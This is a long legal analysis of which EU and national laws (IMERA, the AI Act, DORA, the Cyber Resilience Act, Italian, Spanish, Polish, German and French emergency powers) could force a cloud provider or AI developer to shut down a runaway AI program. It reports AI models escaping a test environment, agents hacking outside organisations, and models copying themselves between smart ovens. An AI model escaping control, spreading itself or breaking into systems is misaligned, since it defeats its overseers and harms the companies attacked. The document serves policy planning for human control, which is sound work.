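Where needed, the Council also adopts a list of crisis-relevant goods and services. Each must be essential for responding to the crisis, and either impossible to replace or indispensable to vital social or economic activities. The Commission cannot use its strongest powers without this list, and most of the limits on national shutdowns also depend on it. The law firm guide *Q&A Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act* (Houthoff, 2024) notes that companies face uncertainty because the Council chooses the goods and services case by case. A cloud provider cannot know in advance whether its service will be on the list.

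### What the Commission may do next

Under Article 27, the Commission can ask companies for information when there is a severe shortage of crisis-relevant goods or services, or one is about to begin. It must first ask for a voluntary answer. If that fails, it can adopt a formal request and send each company a decision with a deadline of up to 20 working days.

Even then, the company may explain why it cannot provide the information, or refuse, with reasons, if answering could significantly disrupt its operations. A cloud provider fighting off an intruder could easily argue that it would. IMERA sets no fine for failing to answer. The questions must also be about stocks, production and shortages, so the Commission could ask how much computing capacity a provider was short of, but not which tenant was running the program.

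Under Article 29, the Commission can issue a priority-rated request, which asks a company to put an order for crisis-relevant goods ahead of its other work, but only in a severe and persistent shortage that its other measures cannot solve. Article 29 does not cover server time, because that is a service. The Commission could probably ask a manufacturer to deliver finished servers to a hospital first, since those are goods, although chips themselves are excluded.

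The request must state that the company is free to refuse, and the company need not give a reason. If it accepts, the order overrides its existing contracts, as a priority-rated order does under the Chips Act. A company that breaks an accepted commitment, intentionally or through gross negligence, can be fined up to €100,000, or up to €25,000 if it is small or medium-sized.

The remaining powers also aim to increase supply. The Commission can speed up approval procedures for products, recommend that states share scarce services or expand capacity, and buy goods and services together with states or on their behalf. None of these powers allows the Commission to order a provider to close an account or a region.

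### How IMERA could soften a shutdown

These powers could still make a suspension order easier to give. If other providers had spare capacity, the Commission could buy it for the states that needed it and recommend that other states share theirs. If hospitals using a cloud region could move their systems elsewhere, an authority could more easily show that closing the region was proportionate. Moving those systems takes time, so this would help more with a closure planned over several days than with an immediate one.

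Emergency mode also protects the movement of specialists. Under Article 21, states must not stop providers of crisis-relevant services from travelling to where they are needed, or block the transport of their equipment. If the Council listed incident response as a crisis-relevant service, the Netherlands could not turn back a team from Luxembourg on its way to a data centre in Amsterdam.

Companies can also prepare voluntary crisis protocols under Article 10, setting out what each will do once emergency mode begins. Cloud providers could agree to isolate affected accounts or to stop renting out new machines for a few hours. These protocols are the closest IMERA comes to stopping a service, and they apply only to companies that choose to take part.

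### When closing a region becomes unlawful

During emergency mode, Article 21 prohibits member states from responding to an internal market emergency with certain measures. Under Article 21(c), they must not restrict the cross-border provision or receipt of services if this disrupts supply chains for crisis-relevant goods and services, or causes or worsens a shortage of them. Recital 43 calls the measures prohibited by Article 21 "manifestly disproportionate" and says they should be assessed under IMERA, not the treaty. On that reading, a state could not justify a prohibited measure under the ordinary free-movement rules.

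Suppose the program has disabled several companies' data centres and the Council has put cloud computing on the list. The Luxembourg authority now wants to give the cloud provider a binding instruction under NIS2.

Article 21(c) is unlikely to prevent an instruction to suspend one hijacked account. The instruction does restrict a cross-border service, since the provider is in Luxembourg and the account's holder may be in Germany. But it does not make cloud computing scarcer, and it frees the machines that the intruder was using. The answer could change if the account belonged to a company that supplied something else on the list, such as software for distributing emergency equipment. Suspending that account could disrupt a protected supply chain even with plenty of computing capacity left.

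Closing a whole region is different because the provider may not have room elsewhere for the displaced work. Suppose it has four regions of equal size, each 80% full. Closing the Irish and Dutch regions would displace work equal to 160% of one region's capacity, and the two remaining regions together would have room for only 40%. The provider could not host three quarters of the displaced work. Unless competitors could take that work on quickly, the instruction would cause a shortage of a crisis-relevant service, so Article 21(c) appears to prohibit the instruction.

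The authority could reduce the risk by keeping the region open for essential customers, but it would have to choose them carefully. Reserving the remaining servers for domestic hospitals would probably count as a ban on exporting a crisis-relevant service, which Article 21(b) prohibits. Article 21 also rules out measures that have no time limit or that discriminate between companies based on where their registered office is. An instruction to isolate infected machines for 48 hours, wherever their users are based, would be much less likely to breach these rules.

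Luxembourg would have several arguments for closing the region anyway. One is that the program caused the shortage, since capacity that an intruder controls is of no use to a hospital. This argument is convincing for the infected machines but weak for the healthy ones next to them.

Timing may also limit the effect of Article 21. It prohibits "introducing" certain measures during emergency mode, so it does not seem to cover an instruction the authority gave beforehand. Since the Council would probably need days to declare an emergency, most instructions given in the first hours would fall outside the prohibition. Article 20 would still require them to be proportionate and to end once they are no longer justified. Article 21(c) is therefore more likely to affect a second wave of closures, when the program reappears after the Council has adopted its list.

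Moberg points to another gap in the wording, which is that Articles 20 and 21 apply only to measures that respond to an internal market emergency. A government could claim that it was responding to a dangerous program on its territory, not to the state of the market. Moberg accepts that this would make the law ineffective, because a state could say the same about almost any measure. A court would have good reason to reject the argument, but the text does not rule it out.

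The authority could also point to Article 2(4), which leaves intact other EU laws with "specific rules on crisis response or crisis management". NIS2 is not among the article's examples, but the list is not exhaustive and NIS2 contains rules for large-scale cyber incidents. The provider would reply that those rules concern networks of officials, while binding instructions are an everyday enforcement power. Both readings are plausible, and no court appears to have chosen between them.

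Because IMERA is a regulation, the provider could immediately raise Article 21(c) in a national court. A judge asked to suspend the instruction might have to decide within hours whether closing a region would cause a shortage. Even if the authority would eventually win, its lawyers might advise it to start with a narrower measure.

### The exception for security and public order

Article 2(6) gives a state a stronger defence. Under it, IMERA does not affect the states' responsibility for national security, or their power to safeguard essential state functions such as territorial integrity and "maintaining law and order". A state may be able to rely on that power against dangers that do not amount to a threat to national security.

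If the program was disabling police radios or the emergency telephone number, a state could make a strong case for closing the region despite Article 21(c). The case would be weaker if the program was only stealing computing time and copying itself, unless the state had evidence of what the program would do next. A state would rarely need the exception to suspend a single account.

In the test case, Luxembourg supervises the provider under NIS2, but the program may be threatening public order in the Netherlands. Luxembourg could not then easily claim to be protecting its own essential functions. The Dutch minister could make that claim for the Netherlands, but under NIS2 can act against the provider only at Luxembourg's request. The two governments would do best to act together, with Luxembourg sending the request and the Netherlands ordering the closure and defending it as necessary for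 Dutch public order.

At least one government has publicly read Article 2(6) broadly. In a statement recorded in the Council of the European Union's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), Estonia said it understood the article, together with the treaty's national-security reservation, to exempt national stockpiles from the law. A court would probably give little weight to one state's statement, and stockpiles are very different from cloud regions. But the statement suggests that governments would use the exception when IMERA interfered with their own crisis plans.

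### What the Commission wanted in 2022

The Commission proposed the law in September 2022 as the Single Market Emergency Instrument. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)459* (2022) shows that this version would have given the Commission more control over companies and governments.

| | 2022 proposal | IMERA |
|---|---|---|
| Vigilance mode | The Commission activates it | The Council activates it |
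| List of crisis-relevant goods and services | The Commission adopts it | The Council adopts it |
| Priority for crisis-relevant goods | The company must accept or justify its refusal within 10 days | The company may refuse without giving reasons |
| Fine for not explaining a refusal | Up to €200,000 | None |
| Fine for breaking an accepted commitment | Up to 1% of average daily turnover per working day | Up to €100,000 in total |
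| Fine for ignoring a compulsory information request | Up to €200,000 | None |
| National restrictions on services | The Commission can order a state to withdraw them | No such power |
| Strategic reserves | The Commission can require a state to build them | No such power |

Whether companies could refuse orders was one of the main points of dispute. In *How resilient will the Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act be?*, Somssich (2025) recalls that the proposal met sharp criticism, and counts the power to make companies prioritise orders without their consent among its most problematic parts. The proposed text did allow a company to decline if it lacked capacity or faced particular hardship, but the company had to give its reasons, which the Commission could publish. Like the final law, the proposal applied priority orders only to goods.

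The removal of the Commission's powers over national measures matters more to a government planning a shutdown. A state would have had to notify the Commission of a draft restriction on services and wait 10 days, except when serious and unforeseeable circumstances required immediate action. The Commission could then have ordered the state to abolish a measure already in force if it obviously breached EU law. Under IMERA, the Commission must instead use the ordinary infringement procedure, which would probably outlast the emergency.

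The proposal also prohibited states from banning types of services unless the ban was "inherent to the nature of the crisis". A government could have used that exception to suspend AI services if an AI system was out of control. The final law contains neither the prohibition nor the exception. Article 21(c) comes from a different part of the proposal and has never had such an exception.

Luxembourg refused to support even the softened law. In its September 2024 statement to the Council, it criticised vague concepts, heavy procedures and a complicated division of responsibilities, which it expected to cause confusion during a crisis. It also feared that giving states official forms for imposing restrictions would encourage them to do so. Yet it supported a list of prohibited measures, the kind of rule that could prevent its own government from closing a region in the test case.

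### Assessments and use so far

Somssich finds that the law seems fit for purpose and at least tries to address every problem that the pandemic caused in the internal market, but questions whether it is flexible enough for different crises. A runaway AI system illustrates the difficulty. In the pandemic, masks and cross-border services were part of the solution and not the source of the danger. A cloud region could be essential to the response while also running the AI system that caused the emergency, and Article 21(c) has no rule for such a service.

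Moberg mainly criticises IMERA for defining a crisis but not an internal market emergency, on which its powers depend. Governments that want to manage an emergency in their own way may therefore end up in court. Moberg also warns that IMERA takes precedence over national emergency law, even over a state of exception under a national constitution. That would be a serious problem for a government relying on national emergency powers to close a data centre, unless Article 2(6) applied. Moberg considers the risk of abuse by the EU smaller, because most states must vote to limit their own powers and the law grants only the measures it lists.

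The EU appears not to have activated either vigilance mode or emergency mode between 29 May and early December 2026. National preparations are incomplete. According to Eunews (2026), the Commission took action in July against most member states, including Luxembourg and the Netherlands, for failing to report that they had fully transposed a companion directive. That directive concerns emergency approval of products, so the delay does not affect the rules on cloud services.

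The Commission must run a stress test at least every two years, using a crisis scenario for a particular sector. It could choose cloud computing and ask national officials which services they would put on the list if they might soon have to shut some down.

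## Which other EU laws can stop a service?

The AI Act comes closest to letting the EU stop an AI system. The Commission can require the developer of a general-purpose model to take it off the EU market, but it cannot give that order to the company whose machines run the model. Under two other laws, orders also go to someone other than the host. DORA, the financial sector's digital resilience law, lets supervisors make banks stop using a cloud provider. The Cyber Resilience Act lets authorities order manufacturers to recall insecure products.

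### Taking a model off the market

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can perform many different tasks. Developers of the most advanced ones must also assess and reduce "systemic risks". The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control as one of these risks. Under Article 88 of the AI Act, only the Commission can enforce the rules for general-purpose models, though national authorities can ask it to act. The Commission enforces them through its AI Office, which has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. The rules cover any developer that places a model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based.

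Article 93 lets the Commission request measures from the developer "where necessary and appropriate". The Commission can request that the developer:

- comply with its basic duties, such as documenting the model;
- reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level; or
- restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

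Only the request to reduce a risk expressly requires an evaluation first. On a literal reading, the Commission could therefore have a model withdrawn on less evidence than it needs to demand a new safeguard. A developer would argue that this result is absurd, and a court would probably want strong evidence before accepting a withdrawal as "necessary and appropriate".

An evaluation takes time because Article 92 requires the AI Office to consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, first. The AI Office can then ask for access to the model. Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755 extends this access to the infrastructure hosting the model. The developer has to arrange the access, even if a cloud provider owns the servers, and the Commission can use it only to examine the model.

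Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers commitments that address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the case. Under product-safety rules that the AI Act borrows, the developer should normally have at least 10 working days to comment on a measure, but the Commission can skip this step in urgent cases.

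A developer that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with a request can be fined under Article 101, although the word "request" suggests that it can decline. The maximum fine is 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion. The Commission must first send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. Article 101 refers to periodic penalty payments in its rules on setting the amount, but it doesn't clearly give the Commission the power to impose them. A developer that ignored a recall might therefore face a single large fine some months later, with no daily penalty in the meantime.

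### Interim measures

The implementing regulation adds a faster route. Under Article 5(3), the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, when there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects. It needs only a prima facie finding that the developer has infringed the Act, but it must order the measures before it opens formal proceedings for a fine.

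A developer would have good grounds to challenge such an order. The Commission adopted the regulation by itself, under two provisions of the AI Act that let it set detailed arrangements for evaluations and fining proceedings. Neither provision mentions interim measures, whereas Parliament and the Council wrote the power to order them into the DSA. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model and that the regulation only settles how to do so quickly. But the regulation links the interim measures to the fining procedure rather than to Article 93, which weakens that reply.

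It is also unclear what would happen to a developer that disobeyed an interim measure. Article 101 provides fines for ignoring a measure under Article 93 but does not mention interim ones, so the Commission would probably have to fine the developer for the underlying infringement.

### Why the order goes to the developer

The AI Act is largely a product-safety law, so its duties for general-purpose models fall on the "provider", which here means the company that develops a model, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name. A cloud company does not become the provider of a model by renting servers to that company.

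Some cloud companies also develop AI models. The Commission could order Google to withdraw a Gemini model, for example, but this would not give the Commission power over the other models that customers run on Google's cloud.

A withdrawal also does not necessarily switch a model off. Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* defines "making available on the market" as supplying a model for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. A developer could stop supplying European customers and keep running the same model in a Dublin data centre for its own research. A recall goes further, because the Act defines the recall of an AI system to include disabling its use. However, that definition covers systems already supplied to users, and the Act does not separately define the recall of a model.

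A request to reduce a risk might be more useful in an emergency, because Article 93 doesn't limit it to measures affecting the market. After an evaluation, the Commission could ask a developer to shut down particular copies of a model. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, who suggests that measures could include cutting a model's internet access until the developer has fixed the safety problem.

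This could partly fill the gap in NIS2 for a model that stops following instructions on servers its developer lawfully rents, because the Commission could turn to the developer instead of the host. Even if the developer could no longer control the model, it would still be the cloud provider's customer and could ask the provider to switch off the machines.

It would not help when somebody else holds the account. If the program in the test case used a published model such as GLM-5.2, the model's developer would have no accounts to close in Ireland or the Netherlands, and a recall could not retrieve copies that other people had downloaded.

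### New powers over AI systems

A chatbot or coding assistant is an AI system, a finished application built on a model. In July 2026 the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, amended the AI Act. Under the amended Article 75, the AI Office alone supervises most AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model. It also supervises AI systems that are part of a very large platform or search engine. Article 75a gives it the powers that national authorities use against unsafe products, and Article 75c adds daily penalties.

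| | General-purpose model | AI system under the AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the order | The model's developer | The system's developer, or a company in the same group that uses the system |
| Strongest measure | Recall | Recall, or making the system inoperable |
| Maximum fine for ignoring it | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Generally the same |
| Daily penalty | No clear power | Up to 5% of average daily income or turnover |
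| Role of national authorities | They can ask the Commission to act | The AI Office must notify them before restricting or recalling a system |

The EU's general market surveillance regulation, (EU) 2019/1020, provides the power to make a system inoperable, which is close to a suspension order. A national authority can ask the AI Office to use its powers by sending a reasoned request, but the Office has up to four months to say whether it will act.

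The same regulation contains one power that could apply to a hosting provider. If there is a serious risk and no other effective way to eliminate it, an authority can require the removal of online content about the product or the display of a warning. If nobody complies, the authority can require online service providers to restrict access to the website or app through which people use the product. A cloud provider that hosts a chatbot's website might receive such an order. As with access restrictions under the DSA, the order would shut users out, but the system could keep running.

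### Models that are still in testing

OpenAI's model was still in testing when it broke into other companies' systems in July, and it is doubtful whether the AI Act covers such a model. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) cites lawyers who say this exemption puts testing out of the Commission's reach. But the Commission told Soares that a developer's duties to reduce systemic risks apply from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement.

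The AI Act's text gives some support both to covering models that a company uses only internally and to excluding them. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out four ways to interpret the Act as covering them, along with the objections. The research exemption is one of the hardest objections to overcome. It does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and one could argue that a model attacking real companies is therefore not exempt. But the Act defines such testing as a planned, temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, and a model's escape hardly fits that definition.

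The Commission's case is stronger if the developer already sells the model in the EU and was only testing a new use for it. If the developer has never released the model, there is nothing to withdraw or recall, and the Commission would have to rely on a request to reduce the risk. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar quoted by Soares, sees no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to unreleased models. The EU courts have not ruled on the question.

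### What the Commission has done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 11 September a Commission spokesman warned that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). By mid-October the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office found insufficient, according to Constantin.

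In November the Commission asked the two companies how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what they had changed since, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The newsletter also reports that civil-society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urged the EU in an open letter to be ready to go as far as removing models from the market. The Commission does not appear to have requested any measure under Article 93 by late November. It was still gathering facts then, about six months after OpenAI's models escaped their test environment in May, an incident Soares describes. Staffing may be part of the reason, since *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the unit responsible for the most advanced models as small.

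Under Article 58 of the GDPR, national data-protection authorities can temporarily ban the processing of personal data. Italy's authority used this power against OpenAI in March 2023, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks. That order, too, went to the developer. A cloud provider could also receive one, because it processes personal data for its customers, but the authority would have to show a breach of data-protection rules. This would be easier if a program was reading hospital records than if it was only copying itself.

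### Making banks leave a cloud provider

DORA, Regulation (EU) 2022/2554, is meant to keep banks, insurers and other financial companies running when their technology fails. Many of these companies depend on the same few technology suppliers, so the three European Supervisory Authorities (for banking, insurance and securities markets) can designate a supplier as critical and oversee it directly.

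ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) reports the first 19 designations, made on 18 November 2025. PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* names Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle, SAP and Deutsche Telekom among them. The official list also includes IBM and two of the largest colocation operators, Equinix and Digital Realty's Interxion. A company not on the list falls outside this oversight, and designation is too slow to use in an emergency. A provider has six weeks to object, according to RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?*

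One of the three authorities acts as the provider's lead overseer. It can investigate the provider and recommend changes, but it cannot order the provider to make them. It can impose daily penalties if the provider withholds information or obstructs an inspection, but not for rejecting a recommendation. DORA instead puts pressure on the provider through its customers, in several steps:

1. The provider has 60 days to say whether it will follow the recommendations or explain why not.
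2. If it does not reply, or its explanation is inadequate, the lead overseer makes this public.
3. The authorities that supervise the banks tell them about the risks and check whether they are dealing with them.
4. If a bank does too little, its supervisor warns it that a decision may follow. Another 60-day period then applies.
5. As a last resort, the supervisor can require the bank to suspend its use of the service, in part or completely, until the provider has addressed the risks. This power is in paragraph 6 of Advisera's *Article 42*.

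If necessary, the supervisor can also make the bank end its contract. National authorities supervise most banks, and the European Central Bank supervises the largest ones in the euro area. Each authority decides for the companies it supervises, so a provider could lose its banking customers in one country and keep them in another. The European Supervisory Authorities' *Guidelines on DORA oversight cooperation* (2024) set out how the authorities should exchange the information they need to follow up on recommendations.

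If a bank suspended its use of Amazon's cloud, its own software there would stop, but Amazon's machines would stay on and a hospital or AI developer using the same data centre would be unaffected. In the test case, a suspension would stop the program only in banks' accounts, and only after a procedure that could take four months. A binding instruction under NIS2 could close the same accounts within hours.

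Supervisors' power to make banks suspend their use of a critical provider has limits, even as a threat, because a bank cannot move its payment systems to another cloud overnight. An abrupt suspension could cause the kind of disruption that DORA is meant to prevent, so supervisors must consider the risk to the bank's operations and give it time to carry out its exit plan. They may also consult the provider's NIS2 authority first. No such decision appears to have been made public by late 2026, only a year after the first providers were designated as critical.

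### Recalling products that depend on the cloud

The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, sets security requirements for connected devices and software sold in the EU. Under Article 54, a national market surveillance authority that suspects a significant cybersecurity risk must evaluate the product. If the product does not meet the requirements, the authority can require the manufacturer to fix, withdraw or recall it. If the manufacturer does not do enough, the authority can restrict the product on its national market. Under Article 56, the Commission can intervene when exceptional circumstances call for immediate action and national authorities have not acted effectively. Article 57 allows measures against a product that meets every requirement but is still dangerous.

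A cloud function counts as part of a product if the product could not perform one of its functions without it and the manufacturer designed the software for it, or had someone else do so under the manufacturer's responsibility. An online service that lets people open a smart lock from their phones would qualify if the lock's manufacturer developed it. The general-purpose cloud platform on which that service runs would not qualify, because the cloud provider developed it independently. A website that does not support the product's functions is also excluded.

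An order against the smart lock could therefore force its manufacturer to shut down the online service, while the cloud provider would lose one customer's workload. The same reasoning might cover an AI assistant that people install on their computers and that sends questions to a model on a remote server. If the manufacturer developed both the assistant and the model, the model could count as part of the product. A chatbot that people use only through a website is much less likely to be covered.

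The Act could matter most outside data centres. Anthropic warned about models that copy themselves between smart ovens, and no order to a cloud provider could stop those ovens. An authority could require the manufacturer to fix the weakness the models exploit through a software update, or to recall the ovens. Neither would be quick, and owners might ignore a recall.

These powers are not yet fully usable. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026, but the main security requirements apply only from 11 December 2027. A product sold before then is generally exempt from those requirements unless the manufacturer substantially modifies it afterwards.

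### Proposals on suppliers and cloud capacity

In January 2026, the Commission proposed a new Cybersecurity Act that would let the EU restrict suppliers from countries that raise cybersecurity concerns. According to the European Parliament's summary, *Cybersecurity Act 2*, the EU and its member states would jointly identify risks in the technology supply chains of 18 critical sectors, taking into account the economic effects and the available alternatives. Mobile network operators would have to remove equipment from high-risk suppliers. Fines could reach 7% of worldwide turnover, more than twice the maximum for ignoring a recall under Article 93.

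Cloud services are probably covered, because NIS2 also has 18 sectors and one of them is digital infrastructure. A cloud provider could therefore have to replace servers or network equipment from a banned supplier, and others might have to stop using a cloud company from a country of concern. In both cases the restriction would depend on where the supplier comes from and who controls it, so a well-run European provider with a dangerous program on its servers would not be a high-risk supplier.

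The Parliament's summary mentions no urgent procedure. If the final law included one, it would speed up a decision about a supplier, but customers would still need time to replace the equipment or move to another service. Parliament and the Council must both approve the proposal, and the Commission has been aiming for a political agreement on the January package by early 2027.

The Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act in June 2026. As a proposal, it could not be the legal basis for an order in late 2026. It is also unlikely to contain a power to shut down data centres, because it grew out of a plan to at least triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years.

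### The Critical Entities Resilience Directive

Directive (EU) 2022/2557 protects essential services against physical threats such as floods, sabotage and terrorism. It lets national authorities inspect critical companies and order them to remedy breaches, but Article 8 exempts digital infrastructure from these powers and the related duties because NIS2 already covers the sector. Member states may still adopt stricter national rules. The directive affects data centres mainly through NIS2. If a state identifies a small operator as critical, for example because the emergency services rely on its building, the operator becomes an essential entity under NIS2 regardless of its size, and the competent authority can use its full NIS2 powers against it.

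## What have member states given themselves the power to switch off?

Italy comes closest to having an express power to order a suspension. Its prime minister can have equipment switched off when the vulnerability of computer networks or systems puts national security at grave and imminent risk. Germany, Poland and the Netherlands would rely mainly on the laws they adopted to transpose NIS2. Spain's best-known power covers telecoms networks. France blocked TikTok during riots in 2024 without using a statute. Ireland has few options until parliament passes its cybersecurity bill.

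General emergency powers matter even where NIS2 applies, because they do not depend on where a provider has its main establishment. A state that would need a request from Luxembourg to act under NIS2 might instead use its own emergency law against machines on its territory, as far as EU law allows.

### Italy: deactivating equipment

Article 5 of Italy's Decree-Law 105/2019 applies when there is a grave and imminent risk to national security connected with the vulnerability of networks, information systems or IT services. The prime minister can then order the total or partial deactivation of devices or products used in those networks and systems or to provide those services, according to the March 2022 consolidated text published by Certifico. A committee of ministers, the CISR, must first adopt a resolution. The measure must be indispensable and proportionate, and can last only as long as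 strictly necessary to remove or reduce the specific risk.

The original decree limited the power to a "cyber crisis", meaning an event that affected national security or that ministries could not handle individually. According to an Italian Senate dossier, the Chamber of Deputies removed that condition, so the prime minister does not have to classify an event as a cyber crisis before acting. The prime minister can also convene the CISR in a crisis, so a decision within hours seems possible.

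Servers are devices, and the software that runs a cloud platform is presumably a product, so the order could cover one rack or every machine in a data centre. Which companies it covers is less clear. Gazzetta Ufficiale's *Testo del decreto-legge 21 settembre 2019, n. 105* (2019) sets up a "national cybersecurity perimeter" of public bodies and companies with a seat in Italy that perform an essential state function or provide an essential service, and whose systems could harm national security if they failed or were misused. Article 5, the emergency clause, does not mention the perimeter. A provider outside the perimeter would argue that the clause still cannot apply to it, because the decree is about the perimeter. The government would answer that the article refers to networks and systems in general, and this reading is closer to the wording.

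The word "vulnerability" could make the article hard to apply in an AI case. There is obviously a vulnerability when a program has broken into a hospital's cloud account, but it is harder to identify one when a developer's model is ignoring instructions on servers the developer lawfully rents. However, the article requires only a risk "connected" with vulnerability, so the government could point to weaknesses in the systems that the model might attack next. This wording gives the government more discretion than NIS2's definition of an incident does.

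Article 5 sets no penalty of its own. The decree's fines, which range from €200,000 to €1.8 million, apply to other breaches, such as failing to report an incident. Article 5 also does not require a judge's approval. The prime minister must inform Copasir, the parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services, within 30 days, as a summary from the Camera dei deputati also notes, but the emergency would probably be over by then. Italy does not appear to have announced any use of the power, although Copasir works largely in secret.

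### Spain: taking over a network

In October 2019 the Spanish government used Royal Decree-Law 14/2019 (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 2019) to give itself the power to take over or intervene in electronic communications networks and services in exceptional cases that might affect public order, public security or national security. The Catalan government challenged the decree, but the Constitutional Court upheld its provisions on networks in 2023 (*Sentencia 10/2023, de 23 de febrero de 2023*).

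By then parliament had replaced them with a narrower power. Article 4(6) of the 2022 telecommunications law (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 2022) allows the government to temporarily take over the management of certain public networks and publicly available communications services to protect public or national security. Public order alone no longer justifies a takeover. The government must inform a court within 24 hours, and the court has 48 hours to decide whether the takeover respects fundamental rights. If it does not, the court annuls it.

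This is a power to manage a service, although whoever manages a network can presumably also switch off part of it. The law's scope is a larger problem, because Article 1 excludes "information society services", the legal term for most online services, unless they are also communications services. The law therefore does not cover ordinary cloud computing. Article 4(6) also excludes networks that a company runs solely for its own use, which probably exempts the private links between a cloud provider's data centres.

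The power does extend to any infrastructure or "associated resource" needed to restore security. The government could arguably take control of a telecoms company's equipment in a colocation building and cut the building's outside connections. This would disconnect the AI system from outside networks, but the system would keep running.

Website blocking follows a separate procedure under Law 34/2002, as explained in *El Gobierno puede intervenir las redes* (2019), a commentary by the law firm Gómez-Acebo & Pombo. That law may be more useful against a cloud provider. Article 8 allows the interruption of an information society service that threatens public security, among other interests. To carry out the interruption, Article 11 lets the responsible body order an intermediary, such as a hosting company, to suspend the service it supplies. However, the body must already have the task of protecting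 the interest at stake, and it needs a judge's authorisation where fundamental rights require one. The legislators were thinking of websites, so a provider could object that a tenant's program offers no service to anyone.

### Poland and Germany: orders under new cybersecurity laws

Poland's NIS2 law adds a power the directive does not contain. According to TVP Info's *Zmiany w krajowym systemie cyberbezpieczeństwa*, the digital affairs minister can issue "protective orders" to limit the effects of an ongoing critical incident. Since 2018, Polish law has defined a critical incident as one that causes significant damage to interests such as public security, the economy or people's lives and health, and that a national response team has classified as critical.

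Drafts from the six years the government spent preparing the reform listed what a protective order could require, including installing a security patch, restricting network traffic and no longer using particular hardware or software. One order could bind many companies, so the minister would not have to write to each provider separately if a program were spreading across several of them. A ban on running a named program would also be much less disruptive than closing a region, provided that the providers could recognise the program.

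But the power applies only once an incident is causing damage, so it would not cover a model that had copied itself but not yet attacked anyone. A binding instruction under NIS2 can also be used to prevent an incident.

Poland's president referred the law to the Constitutional Tribunal in February 2026 (Notes from Poland, *Poland tightens cybersecurity rules targeting non-NATO suppliers*, 2026). The referral did not block the law, which appeared in the official journal on 2 March (Dziennik Ustaw, *Ustawa o zmianie ustawy o krajowym systemie cyberbezpieczeństwa*, 2026).

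Germany's NIS2 law stays closer to the directive than the Dutch law does. It took effect in December 2025 and rewrote the act governing the BSI, the federal cybersecurity agency. The BSI can order an essential entity to take the measures needed to prevent or remedy a security incident. The Dutch law omits this wording, so the BSI has a better argument than the Dutch authorities that it can instruct a cloud provider that has done nothing wrong. The NIS2 limits on legitimate accounts and foreign-based providers still apply.

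The BSI can also order telecoms companies with more than 100,000 customers to redirect harmful traffic or clean up infected systems, which could slow a program's spread through household devices.

German authorities can fall back on police law. In Hesse, where Frankfurt's data centres are, they can take whatever measures are necessary to avert a danger to public safety. If the danger is serious and immediate and they cannot avert it otherwise, they can also give orders to people who did not cause it, such as a data-centre operator. The law does not mention computers, and a court would closely examine whether the officers understood the danger well enough to justify cutting the power.

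### France's statutes

The French government can declare a state of emergency under a 1955 law if serious breaches of public order create an imminent danger, or if an event amounts to a public disaster. Only parliament can extend it beyond 12 days. During the emergency, the interior minister can take "any measure" to interrupt an online public communication service that incites or glorifies terrorism. This would include ordering the company that hosts the service to act, but the power would not cover a program that merely copies itself between servers, because the program isn't publishing anything.

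Requisition is more promising. Article L. 2215-1 of the local government code lets a prefect, the central government's representative in a department, requisition goods, services and staff in an emergency when the prefect's usual means are no longer enough. The prefect can also prescribe any useful measure until the breach of public order ends, and refusing to comply is a crime. Prefects have used this power to get fuel out of depots during strikes. Using it to stop a service would reverse its usual purpose, but the wording does not rule that out. A prefect could, for instance, requisition a data centre's technicians and have them disconnect a customer's racks.

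A 2013 military planning law lets the prime minister decide what measures "operators of vital importance" must take in a major crisis affecting the security of information systems. The list of operators is secret, so outsiders cannot tell which cloud companies are on it. The law also allows state services to enter the systems from which a very serious cyberattack is coming and neutralise its effects without the provider's cooperation.

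### The TikTok block in New Caledonia

Riots broke out on 13 May 2024 in New Caledonia, a French territory in the Pacific, over a planned constitutional amendment to change who could vote in local elections. Several people died over the next two days. Armed groups fought in the streets, rioters destroyed public buildings and set up roadblocks, and prisoners in Nouméa mutinied.

On 14 May the prime minister decided to block TikTok, where videos inciting violence were spreading quickly. The territory's post and telecommunications office, which runs its only mobile operator, imposed the block the next day, according to a ruling by France's highest administrative court (Conseil d'État, 2024). The government also declared a state of emergency on 15 May. The emergency ended after 12 days, but the block lasted until 29 May.

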